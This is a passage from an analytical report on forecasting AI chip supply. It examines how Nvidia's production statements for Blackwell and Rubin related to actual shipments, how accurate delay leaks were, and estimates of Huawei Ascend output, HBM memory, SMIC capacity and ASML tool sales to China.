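| Late August 2024 | Nvidia confirms the mask change and forecasts several billion dollars of revenue by late January | Corrected design |
| 20 November 2024 | Nvidia has shipped 13,000 samples and plans production shipments by late January | End of qualification |
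| Early December 2024 | Release | Production shipments |
| February 2025 | Nvidia reports $11.0 billion of revenue for the quarter to 26 January | Ramp |

When Nvidia made its May statement, Blackwell was still at about the engineering-sample stage. Nvidia then found that it couldn't make enough working copies. In late August, the company said it had changed a mask to improve yield. According to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*, Huang said that the change was complete and that the chip had needed no functional changes.

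A yield problem explains how Nvidia could ship working samples of a chip that wasn't ready for volume production. If only one package in five works, a factory can still supply a few thousand samples by picking out the working packages, but each one costs as much as making five. Nvidia acknowledged that it had produced some low-yielding Blackwell material to meet demand, and that this had hurt its gross margin.

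Nvidia didn't say what caused the low yield. According to reports relayed by Tom's Hardware, the GPU dies, silicon bridges, interposer and substrate expanded by different amounts as they heated, causing packages to warp and fail. Nvidia reportedly redesigned the GPU's top metal layers and the bumps that connect it to the package. If so, the fault was relatively cheap to fix, because a factory can finish partly processed wafers with new masks for the top layers.

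The revenue figures suggest that TSMC did have many such wafers. Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q4, outlook eases AI infrastructure spending fears for now* quotes Kress on the $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 January. With 27 weeks from wafer start to sale, the wafers for chips sold by that date had to enter the factory by about 21 July, or by late August at the fast end of the range. A great many wafers must therefore have been in progress before Nvidia announced the fix. When Huang said in August that he expected to "start production in Q4", he probably meant the output of finished, corrected chips, since the first wafers must already have been in the factory. His "start production" therefore referred to a later stage than his "full production" in May.

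The length of Blackwell's delay depends on which original schedule is used. On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2024, Huang said that production shipments would start in the second quarter and ramp in the third, and that customers would have data centres running in the fourth. TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates the release to early December. Even if Huang meant Nvidia's fiscal second quarter, which ended on 28 July, the first shipments were more than four months late. SemiAnalysis had expected production of a chip called the B100 to start in the middle of the third quarter. In August it changed this to low-volume production of the B200 starting in the middle of the fourth, which implies a delay of about three months. SiliconANGLE (2024) gives the original plan only as the second half of 2024, and by that schedule Blackwell was on time.

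ABC News' *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips* reports that Kress said in November that production shipments would begin in the fiscal fourth quarter, which was already three weeks old. Nvidia met this new date, unlike the earlier one. SiliconANGLE reports 13,000 samples, which would fill about 180 racks of 72 GPUs and are far more than a designer needs to test a chip. But they are only 4–5% of the 260,000–330,000 Blackwells that Nvidia's revenue implies for that quarter. A report that a chip designer has shipped thousands of units therefore does not by itself show that production shipments have begun.

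### Rubin

| Date | Statement or event | Stage Rubin had reached |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | Chips are "in fab" | After tape-out, before the designer had working chips |
| 19 November 2025 | Nvidia has received silicon and is testing it | First silicon |
| 5 January 2026 | Huang: "full production" | Tests in Nvidia's labs, no customer samples yet |
| Late February 2026 | First samples go to customers | Engineering samples |
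| 31 May 2026 | "Ramping into full production", with production shipments from the fall | Server makers building systems, memory qualification ending |
| 15 July 2026 | Huang denies a delay and says that large-scale production is coming | Last weeks before shipment |
| Early August 2026 | First racks ship for revenue | Production shipments |
| 26 August 2026 | Kress forecasts about 20% of data-centre revenue | Early ramp |
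| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia reports nearly $20 billion for the quarter to 25 October | Ramp |

Nvidia's dates for Rubin were consistent. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia expected volume production in 2026, and in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) it narrowed this to a ramp in the second half of the year. Nvidia did not change that window in later statements, and the chip shipped near the beginning of it. A forecast based only on Nvidia's guidance as of November 2025 would have been correct.

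The January announcement was much more confusing. *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (Klotz, 2026) reported that the platform was officially in full production but would come out in the second half of the year. *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that all six of the platform's chips were back from the manufacturers and that customers would soon be able to try the technology. But Nvidia had already received Rubin silicon by November. *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that customers got their first samples seven weeks after the announcement.

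First shipments were in early August, so the usual lag puts the start of wafer production in late January, and the full range of lags puts it between about 10 December and early March. So "full production" on 5 January could have meant that TSMC had started the first production wafers or was about to, but it can't have meant that finished accelerators were coming out in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* dates the production ramp for the platform's components to the spring.

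On 31 May Nvidia (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production", which sounds like an earlier stage than the one it had claimed in January. The end of the release was more useful because it dated the first production shipments to the fall. The first racks shipped about seven weeks before the fall began. Nvidia may have allowed extra time after its experience with Blackwell, or the first racks may have been a small batch sent ahead of the main shipments.

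Rubin's early start also shortens the memory intervals given earlier, which were based on the planned date. SK Hynix's first HBM4 samples came about 17 months before Rubin shipped, not 18 to 21.

In August, Kress forecast that Rubin would make up about 20% of data-centre revenue, which Tom's Hardware calculated to be about $19.9 billion. Rubin revenue was nearly $20 billion, but that was slightly less than 19% of data-centre revenue, which totalled $107.6 billion instead of the roughly $99 billion that the forecast implied. Part of the difference came from Hopper products for China, which Nvidia had left out of its forecast. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of revenue from these products. Applying the 20% to actual data-centre revenue would have overestimated Rubin revenue by at least $1.5 billion.

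Nvidia's corresponding forecast for Blackwell, "several billion dollars", was much less accurate. Tom's Hardware took it to mean between $2 billion and $10 billion, and Nvidia reported $11.0 billion. Timing probably explains most of the difference in accuracy. Nvidia made the Blackwell forecast two months before the quarter began, when it had only just fixed the chip. It made the Rubin forecast a month into the quarter, when racks were already shipping and every major cloud company had placed orders.

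Nvidia described both ramps as the fastest in its history. This is true in dollars, but the company's quarterly revenue nearly tripled between them. Blackwell made up 28% of total revenue in its first quarter, and Rubin made up 17%. Rubin also shipped for nearly 12 weeks of its first quarter, starting in early August, while Blackwell shipped for about eight if its sales began in early December. On that assumption, Rubin brought in about $1.7 billion per week of shipping, only about 25% more than Blackwell's roughly $1.4 billion.

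### What each phrase was worth

The table below lists Nvidia's phrases in roughly the order they become true of a chip. The gaps run to early December 2024 for Blackwell and early August 2026 for Rubin.

| Phrase | Earliest stage it is compatible with | Observed gap to first production shipments |
|---|---|---|
| "In fab" | First wafers in the factory after tape-out | 11 months (Rubin) |
| "Received silicon back" | First silicon, tested only by the designer | 8.5 months (Rubin) |
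| "In full production" | About the start of the first production wafers, before customer samples | 6.5 months (Blackwell), 7 months (Rubin), or already shipping (Rubin, August 2026) |
| "Shipped samples" | Engineering samples | 4–7 months (Blackwell), 5 months (Rubin) |
| "Production ramp is scheduled to begin" in a given quarter | Corrected design with wafers in progress | 3 months (Blackwell) |
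| "Ramping into full production" | Server makers building systems before any sale | 2 months (Rubin), or already shipping (Rubin, August 2026) |
| "Production shipments" to begin in a given period | A plan, with nothing sold yet | 6.5 months and 2 weeks (Blackwell), 5 and 2 months (Rubin) |
| "Has shipped" | Production shipments | None |

The most useful phrase was "production shipments" when Nvidia gave a period for them. Blackwell missed the period that Huang gave in May 2024, but Nvidia used the phrase again in November 2024, February 2026 and May 2026, and each time the first shipments came within the period or before it. The last two statements concern the same event, so the record is two successes and one failure. The periods were also wide. Kress told investors in February 2026 that production shipments would begin in "the second half of the year", so a first shipment on any day from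 July to December would have matched her statement.

The phrase "in full production" was the least informative about shipment timing, because Nvidia used it both seven months before the first Rubin shipments and three weeks after them. In the Nvidia (2026) results release of 26 August, Huang describes Vera Rubin as "now in full production", while the list of highlights describes the platform as "ramping into full production".

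The two early gaps of 6.5 and 7 months agree partly by luck. If Blackwell had started in mid-August 2024, as SemiAnalysis originally expected, its gap would have been just under three months. Three to seven months is a better range for a chip that Nvidia describes as "in full production" before selling any. The mask change also lengthened Blackwell's gap from samples to shipments, but Rubin took five months without any reported mask change. A short gap after samples is possible, but I wouldn't assume one.

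Two other phrases can mislead because they refer to customers' data centres rather than factories. On 26 August, Nvidia reported Vera Rubin racks "running at partners". Some of those racks may have been samples, since customers had been receiving samples since February and the first racks had shipped for revenue only weeks earlier. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said that its largest cloud customers had brought Vera Rubin systems "into production" in about a month, twice as fast as with Blackwell. "Production" here means that the systems were doing the customers' normal work.

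That last figure still suggests a lag of about one month from delivery to useful computing for the largest buyers, and about two for Blackwell systems. Smaller buyers may well take longer. The firmest evidence that outside users can get the new chips is general availability, when a cloud company offers them to any customer. In November, Nvidia listed Vera Rubin services at Oracle and Google that had reached general availability, at most three and a half months after the first shipments.

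### Why Nvidia words its statements this way

Nvidia doesn't define "full production" in its releases of May 2024 or May 2026, but the legal notices in them partly explain its approach. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they identify the forecasts as forward-looking. In May 2024 Nvidia listed "the Blackwell platform in full production" as a forward-looking statement, although the sentence was in the present tense. The same notice lists manufacturing defects as a reason results might differ, a warning that became relevant three months later.

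A forecaster should accept the classification and read "full production" as an expectation, but this doesn't mean that Nvidia knew the claim was false. Lawyers make these lists as broad as they can, and the same list includes the expanding reach of generative AI. Nvidia gave a stronger caveat in the May 2026 release, where it wrote that many of the products described "remain in various stages" and that it would offer them only if and when they became available.

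It also matters who is speaking. Huang used "full production" in press release quotes and a trade show keynote. Kress, who addresses investors, mostly spoke of samples, ramps and production shipments, and gave a quarter or half-year for them. A finance chief has a strong reason to be careful because investors can check a revenue forecast three months later. Huang also named quarters on earnings calls, but Blackwell missed the quarters he gave in May 2024, and in August he moved the start of production to the fourth quarter.

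Companies also have practical reasons to announce a chip early. Tom's Hardware explains that partners have to prepare their software and hardware before deploying Vera Rubin, and that different partners receive different parts of the platform for this purpose. A cloud company that hears about the new racks only when they ship will not have the right power and cooling ready. The January announcement of "full production" was a reasonable signal for these partners to begin preparing, even though it was a poor guide to when the racks would arrive.

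The Vera Rubin platform has six chips, including a GPU, a central processor and several networking chips, and each has its own schedule. If TSMC were making one of them in quantity, Nvidia could justify calling the platform "in production" while the GPU was still in testing. Nvidia did not give separate dates for the six chips in any of its January statements.

### Applying the table to two other chips

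OpenAI used "production" to mean the tape-out of its Jalapeño chip, which is an earlier stage than any at which Nvidia used the word. The table's "earliest stage" for production phrases therefore holds only for Nvidia, the one company it is based on. When a company with no record says a chip is in production, it may mean only that the design is finished.

The intervals between physical stages of Nvidia's chips should apply to OpenAI's Jalapeño better than Nvidia's phrases do. Engineering samples of Jalapeño were running in the lab by June 2026. Because OpenAI is its own customer, this could correspond to either "received silicon back" or "shipped samples" in Nvidia's statements. The first would put the start of volume deliveries in February or March 2027, and the second between October 2026 and January 2027. OpenAI's plan for a first deployment at the end of 2026 falls within the second range,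 so it is plausible but leaves little time to correct a fault. The samples ran at the intended speed and power, but this is only partly reassuring, because Blackwell's samples also worked and its fault was in the yield.

Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for running trained AI models, is closer to Nvidia's usual practice. In August Nvidia announced that it was "now in full production". Based on the full range of gaps in the table, its first production shipments could fall anywhere from before the announcement to late March 2027. According to a headline on Tom's Hardware's site, an Nvidia executive talked in the spring about shipping such a product in 2026. That plan narrows the range more than the announcement does because it specifies a year for shipments.

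### Leaks and delay reports

The August 2024 report of a Blackwell delay was unusually well sourced. *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relays The Information's account, which drew on two people who help produce the chip and its server hardware. A Microsoft employee and another person also said Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week. Nvidia wouldn't discuss what it had told customers, but said production was "on track to ramp" later in the year.

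The Information's report and Nvidia's reply both turned out to be right, though the report was slightly pessimistic in expecting big shipments only in the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia admitted the mask change within four weeks, and shipments began before the end of the year. If Nvidia's $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue had come in evenly from early December to 26 January, about half of it would have fallen in 2024. Revenue rises during a ramp, so the true share was probably lower. Nvidia's reply left out that the chip was already behind the schedule Huang had given in May.

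The same thing happened with the reports of overheating racks in November 2024. Kress responded by describing Nvidia's plans to expand Blackwell production. The chips shipped a few weeks later as planned, but faults in the racks delayed volume shipments of complete systems until spring 2025. Kress's statement was the better guide to when Nvidia would record revenue, while the leak was more useful for predicting when large clusters would be running.

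The July 2026 reports about Rubin are harder to judge because they concern more than one product. 杨, in *黄仁勋回怼SemiAnalysis的产品延期论，称英伟达Vera Rubin将按计划向客户交付*, writes that SemiAnalysis had reported a delay to Nvidia's next-generation server racks, caused by trouble making a circuit board that connects their modules. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*, reports that Huang called such claims "not true" at an event in Tokyo on 15 July. Huang said that Vera Rubin was already in production and that large-scale production was coming, but gave no timetable.

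Huang was right about Vera Rubin itself, since the first racks shipped about three weeks later. But the report probably concerned a different rack. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that Huang didn't address a rumoured delay of the Kyber NVL144 racks from 2027 to 2028, and asks what this means for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, and Kress repeated in November that it was on track. 华尔街见闻, the Chinese outlet that published 杨's article, also ran a headline on 12 July that Rubin Ultra was not delayed. These denials don't give a date for the Kyber rack, and the first Vera Rubin shipments aren't evidence of whether it is delayed.

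| Report | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, August 2024 | Blackwell is at least three months late, with big shipments in early 2025 | Right about the fault and the delay, slightly late on volume |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2024 | Production moves from the middle of the third quarter to the middle of the fourth | Right to within about three weeks |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Blackwell racks overheat | Right about racks, no effect on the first chip sales |
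| Tsai and Hsiao, December 2025 | SK Hynix moves HBM4 mass production to the third quarter of 2026 | Roughly right, but Rubin still shipped on time |
| DonanımHaber, February 2026 | Micron will miss the first phase of HBM4 supply for Rubin | Contradicted by Micron a month later |
| TrendForce, April 2026 | Rubin faces delay risks and lower volume in 2026 | No delay to the start, lower volume looks right |
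| SemiAnalysis, July 2026 | Nvidia's next-generation racks are late | Vera Rubin wasn't late, the Kyber rack is unresolved |

Revenue gives a rough check on TrendForce's forecast. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Blackwell, $20 billion would buy 480,000–610,000 accelerators. The number of Rubins is probably lower, because a Rubin should cost more and the $20 billion also covers other parts of the platform. TrendForce's reduced forecast implies about 1.7 million Rubins in 2026. To reach that, Nvidia would have to ship at least another 1.1 million between 25 October and the end of December, about twice as many as in the first 12 weeks. It may get close if shipments rise steeply, but its output gives no reason to return to the higher forecast that TrendForce abandoned in April.

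Seven reports are too few to give a success rate for leaks, and they aren't a random sample, because people remember the leaks that came true. The details of the successful reports are more informative than the count. Most of them named a specific part and problem, such as the Blackwell GPU's design or the cooling of its racks. They were usually right about the problem but less reliable about how it would affect the date of the first shipment, because Nvidia could use another memory supplier or sell chips before the racks were ready.

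How much a report should change a forecast therefore depends on which part it concerns. The August 2024 reports concerned the GPU itself, and Nvidia had nothing to sell without it, so they justified moving the forecast date of first shipments by the full three months. A report about one of three memory suppliers justified a smaller change, to the expected volume and not to the start date.

Forecasters also need to check which product a report or denial refers to, because Nvidia uses the Rubin name for several. In February 2026 Tom's Hardware listed the Rubin CPX chip as part of the platform, but a later headline on its site refers to Nvidia shelving it. A separate Rubin chip for scientific simulations is due only in 2028, according to Observer. Reports that "Rubin" is late, cancelled or shipping could therefore all be true at once if they refer to different chips.

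## Chinese accelerators, where companies disclose little

Nvidia's statements and the leaks about it could be checked against its reported revenue. No such check exists for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend, China's leading accelerator. Huawei announces chips and release dates but doesn't publish unit sales. Its main foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), unlike TSMC, doesn't break down its revenue by process node. Analysts therefore estimate Ascend output from the supply of logic dies, memory and factory tools, and published figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million.

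### Estimates for 2025

Huawei shipped two main Ascend models in 2025. The 910B has one logic die, while the 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM.

The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. In June 2025 he told Congress that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" AI chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Both had an interest in the estimate, since Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that the controls weren't working, and Nvidia wanted permission to sell its own chips in China.

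Most analysts' estimates fell in between. The SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated 805,000 from the supply of dies and memory. The research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, according to Epoch AI. After the year ended, IDC put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, as reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

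| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Compared with IDC's later count |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | at least 75% lower |
| Bernstein | 350,000 910B and 350,000 910C | 14% lower |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C | 1% lower |
| Nvidia | 1 million | 23% higher |

IDC's count is also an estimate, but it can be checked for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that publishes its volumes. IDC counted 116,000 Cambricon cards for 2025. The company's annual report lists 117,436 units sold, of which Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 were small chips for other devices. By that estimate, IDC's count was about 5% too high, although IDC may have used Cambricon's own figures, which it couldn't do for Huawei. Cambricon also made 9% more units than it sold, so accurate counts of production and sales could differ by that much.

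In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a deliberately aggressive scenario, which he described as double the highest public estimate. SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier as its central estimate, and IDC's count later supported it. McGuire's main conclusion doesn't depend on whether the figure was aggressive, because he found Huawei far behind Nvidia even at that volume.

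Kessler's figure may have covered only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, as Epoch AI suggests. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* also describes it as an estimate of what Huawei manufactures "indigenously". Kessler's quoted words don't include this limit, but it would explain most of the gap, since many of the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped contained foreign parts.

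Counting dies as finished packages can also double an estimate. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. If every package took two dies, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 accelerators. The House committee made a related mistake by describing SemiAnalysis's total of roughly 800,000, which included 910Bs, as 910Cs alone. Because the 910B is much weaker, this overstates the total computing power by about 13%.

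### Dies and memory from abroad

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC before the US stopped it from doing so, according to Patel and colleagues. That was probably more than it needed for all the Ascend chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2024 (450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs) imply 550,000 dies, and its figures for 2025 imply 1.46 million. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used only about 2.5 million dies over the two years. SMIC also made Ascend dies in those years, but Huawei's shipments provide almost no evidence of how many.

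Teardowns confirm that Huawei used the imported parts. The research firm TechInsights opened 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older HBM2E memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. A teardown is very good evidence of who made the parts in a particular chip, but it can't show what share of 600,000 chips had the same parts or whether Huawei has since switched suppliers.

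Memory was scarcer than dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that China acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including the 7 million that Samsung shipped in December 2024. At eight stacks per 910C, that is enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

In a later analysis of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimated how much of this stock was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, which at 16 gigabytes each hold about 166 million gigabytes. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages. At a packaging yield of 80%, the remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

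The estimate of 280,000 is very sensitive to the assumed yield because it depends on the difference between two much larger numbers. The same calculation gives 410,000 at a packaging yield of 90% and 150,000 at 70%.

### Two forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Ascend output to fall in 2026. They thought the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025 and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks the next year. That would be enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI instead estimates 1.5 million Ascends, almost twice the 2025 total:

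| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts of how many accelerators Chinese HBM can supply are nearly the same, but partly by coincidence. Epoch AI counted 950DTs, which use four stacks each, while SemiAnalysis counted 910Cs, which use eight. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips therefore contain only about half as many stacks as SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make.

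Most of the difference comes from the 950PR. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it anyway, in a chip designed for the stage when a model processes its prompt, where memory speed matters less. SemiAnalysis was right about the HBM shortage but didn't expect Huawei to design a high-volume chip to get around it.

The smuggled memory is the most speculative part of Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI assumes that two Samsung distributors' above-normal revenue came from restricted HBM, and divides that revenue by $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. SemiAnalysis believed that this route had closed in 2025. Without smuggled memory, Epoch AI's total would fall by about 230,000, to 1.27 million, still more than four times SemiAnalysis's forecast.

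No full-year count for 2026 exists yet, but the evidence so far favours the higher forecast. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips, including about 750,000 of the 950 series, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. This is only partly independent support for Epoch AI's forecast, which also used a press report of Huawei's 750,000 target. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't meet demand. Shipments somewhat below 1.5 million therefore seem more likely than shipments above it.

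Research firms often don't count the same chips. In April, DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million. Combining IDC's total for 2025 with DIGITIMES's for 2026 would give growth of only 29%.

Estimates can look even further apart when some count chips and others count "equivalents". Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI forecast 1.07 million Ascend 950s. By its figures, a B300 does 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second as a 950, so that forecast equals about 159,000 B300-equivalents. The 910Cs would add to this total, but the two estimates are much closer than they first appear.

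### SMIC's capacity, yield and production time

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Wall Street Journal's figure for all of China in 2025 was about 30,000 a month. Some of the gap may come from comparing a year-end rate with an average for the year.

Yield matters more than this disagreement. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of working dies falls exponentially with their size:

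die yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it would supply about 50 working dies for the 950 but only about 14 for the 910C. A forecaster who applied the 910C's output per wafer to the 950 could therefore underestimate production by a factor of three, although the 950 uses a newer SMIC process that may have more defects.

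At 50 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%, 750,000 950PRs would need only about 3,100 wafers a month. This is 7–10% of estimated 2025 capacity, which supports SemiAnalysis's view that memory limits Huawei more than logic does. But according to UDN, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028. Liang could be right if yields are much lower than assumed here, or if phone chips and other accelerators take most of the wafers. Cambricon, for instance, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

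SMIC also takes longer than TSMC to make chips. JP Morgan estimates about eight months from wafer start to a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The 27-week timeline for TSMC's customers is therefore too short for Huawei. At that pace, wafers started after April 2026 would become finished accelerators only in 2027, so capacity SMIC adds in the second half of 2026 wouldn't increase 2026 output.

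The same lag helps date individual chips. The 950PR had been on the market for three months by June 2026, according to Feith, so SMIC probably started the chip's first production wafers around July 2025. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. If the original date was the fourth quarter of 2027, when Huawei planned to ship the 960's large system, the chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027. In that case, SMIC would have had to start wafers by about July 2026, two months before the announcement.

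Memory production causes a similar delay. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting an HBM wafer to a finished accelerator, and treats estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end rates. Together, these assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from almost 1 million to 240,000.

### Tool imports and ASML's sales to China

Chinese customs data classifies imports of chipmaking equipment by where they were shipped from, not by manufacturer. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion. Yet the three largest US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. They now make many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, whose combined shipments to China reached a record $9.1 billion. A forecaster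 who counted only direct imports from the United States would therefore greatly underestimate how much US equipment reaches China.

Customs data also shows where in China the equipment goes. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that imports were increasingly going to Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. This is useful because several factories linked to Huawei are in Shenzhen, in Guangdong, but the same regions also have factories that make memory and older kinds of chips.

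ASML's sales are a better measure of lithography capacity, because China has no commercially viable lithography machines of its own. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it makes its 7-nanometre chips on immersion DUV machines, which print fine patterns through a layer of water and need several exposures to match one EUV exposure. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

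Export controls strongly influenced these purchases. In late 2023 the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's more advanced immersion models. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The older model can also make 7-nanometre chips, but less efficiently.

Chinese buyers often have time to order before a ban takes effect. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands may adopt a US restriction six months later or not at all. Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions* reports that China's imports of chipmaking tools were 80% higher in October 2023 than a year earlier. In *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, an economist at the Centre for European Reform attributed a surge in China's imports from the Netherlands to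 buyers stocking up before the controls.

ASML offers a different explanation, saying it had "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and was working through their old orders, as heise reported. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, a machine's delivery date may have little to do with when its buyer needs more chips.

China's share of ASML's system sales jumped from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then was 23% a year later. The fall looks like a collapse in Chinese buying, but ASML's sales to everyone else had grown quickly:

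| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's system sales | €5.6 billion | €8.4 billion |
| China's share | 42% | 23% |
| System sales to China | €2.3 billion | €1.9 billion |

In euros, sales to China fell by only about 18%. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total revenue in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026, or about €8.9 billion. These full-year figures imply a decline of only about 6%, whereas ASML (2025) had forecast in October 2025 that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026.

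### Inferring chip output from tool purchases

The best argument for using tool purchases as evidence is that stockpiled scanners can still add capacity later. SMIC can't expand its 7-nanometre production without immersion scanners, and nearly all of them come from abroad, so past deliveries set an upper limit on what it can make. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's capacity to keep growing partly because Chinese companies bought years' worth of tools in advance. If SMIC immediately installed a scanner delivered in the third quarter of 2025, and needed 9 to 12 months to reach volume production and another eight months to produce the first chips, the Ascend chips would appear between about December 2026 and May 2027.

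However, a forecaster can't tell whether SMIC, or any other buyer, installed the machine immediately. It may be in storage, or in a factory that makes car chips or ordinary memory. The House committee found only limited growth in China's advanced logic revenue and capacity since the controls began, despite the surge in tool purchases. Even with a working scanner, Huawei can't produce additional Ascends if it lacks memory for them.

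A ban can also make production rise while equipment imports fall, because buyers import more machines than they can use before the deadline and install them from storage afterwards. Something like this may be happening in 2026, when ASML's sales to China are slightly down and Huawei expects to ship about twice as many Ascend chips. However, most of that increase comes from the 950PR's use of slower memory and from the remaining HBM stockpile, rather than from new scanners.

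For forecasts of the next year or so, memory supply and Huawei's choice of chip design are much better guides than tool purchases. Tool purchases may become more informative later in the decade. Epoch AI expects China's HBM supply to grow quickly through 2028, and says SMIC's wafer output could limit production if Huawei then puts more logic in each package.

New restrictions could soon distort the equipment figures again. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would press allies to tighten their controls on tools for SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House China committee warned the same month that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn. A rise in ASML's Chinese sales in the fourth quarter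 would not by itself justify higher Ascend estimates for 2027, because the threat of a ban would be enough to explain it.

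## Turning the signals into a dated forecast of hardware supply

Orders, capacity estimates, company statements and leaks help a forecaster only if they change the forecast's date or quantity. The date depends on which event the forecaster is predicting, and the possible events for a single chip can be most of a year apart.

| Event | When Rubin reached it | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
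| First customer sample | Late February 2026 | Nvidia's statement |
| First production shipment | Early August 2026 | Nvidia's statement, often without an exact day |
| $5 billion of revenue in one quarter | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's quarterly results |
| Half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Not by 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's results, if they give a share |
| 1 gigawatt of working systems | Unknown | Estimates from sales and data-centre reports |

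A single chip or rack is enough for either of the first two events, so neither is strong evidence of supply. Working capacity matters most to AI developers, but nobody publishes it for each chip. A revenue threshold is a reasonable compromise because it requires real volume and Nvidia usually gives the figure.

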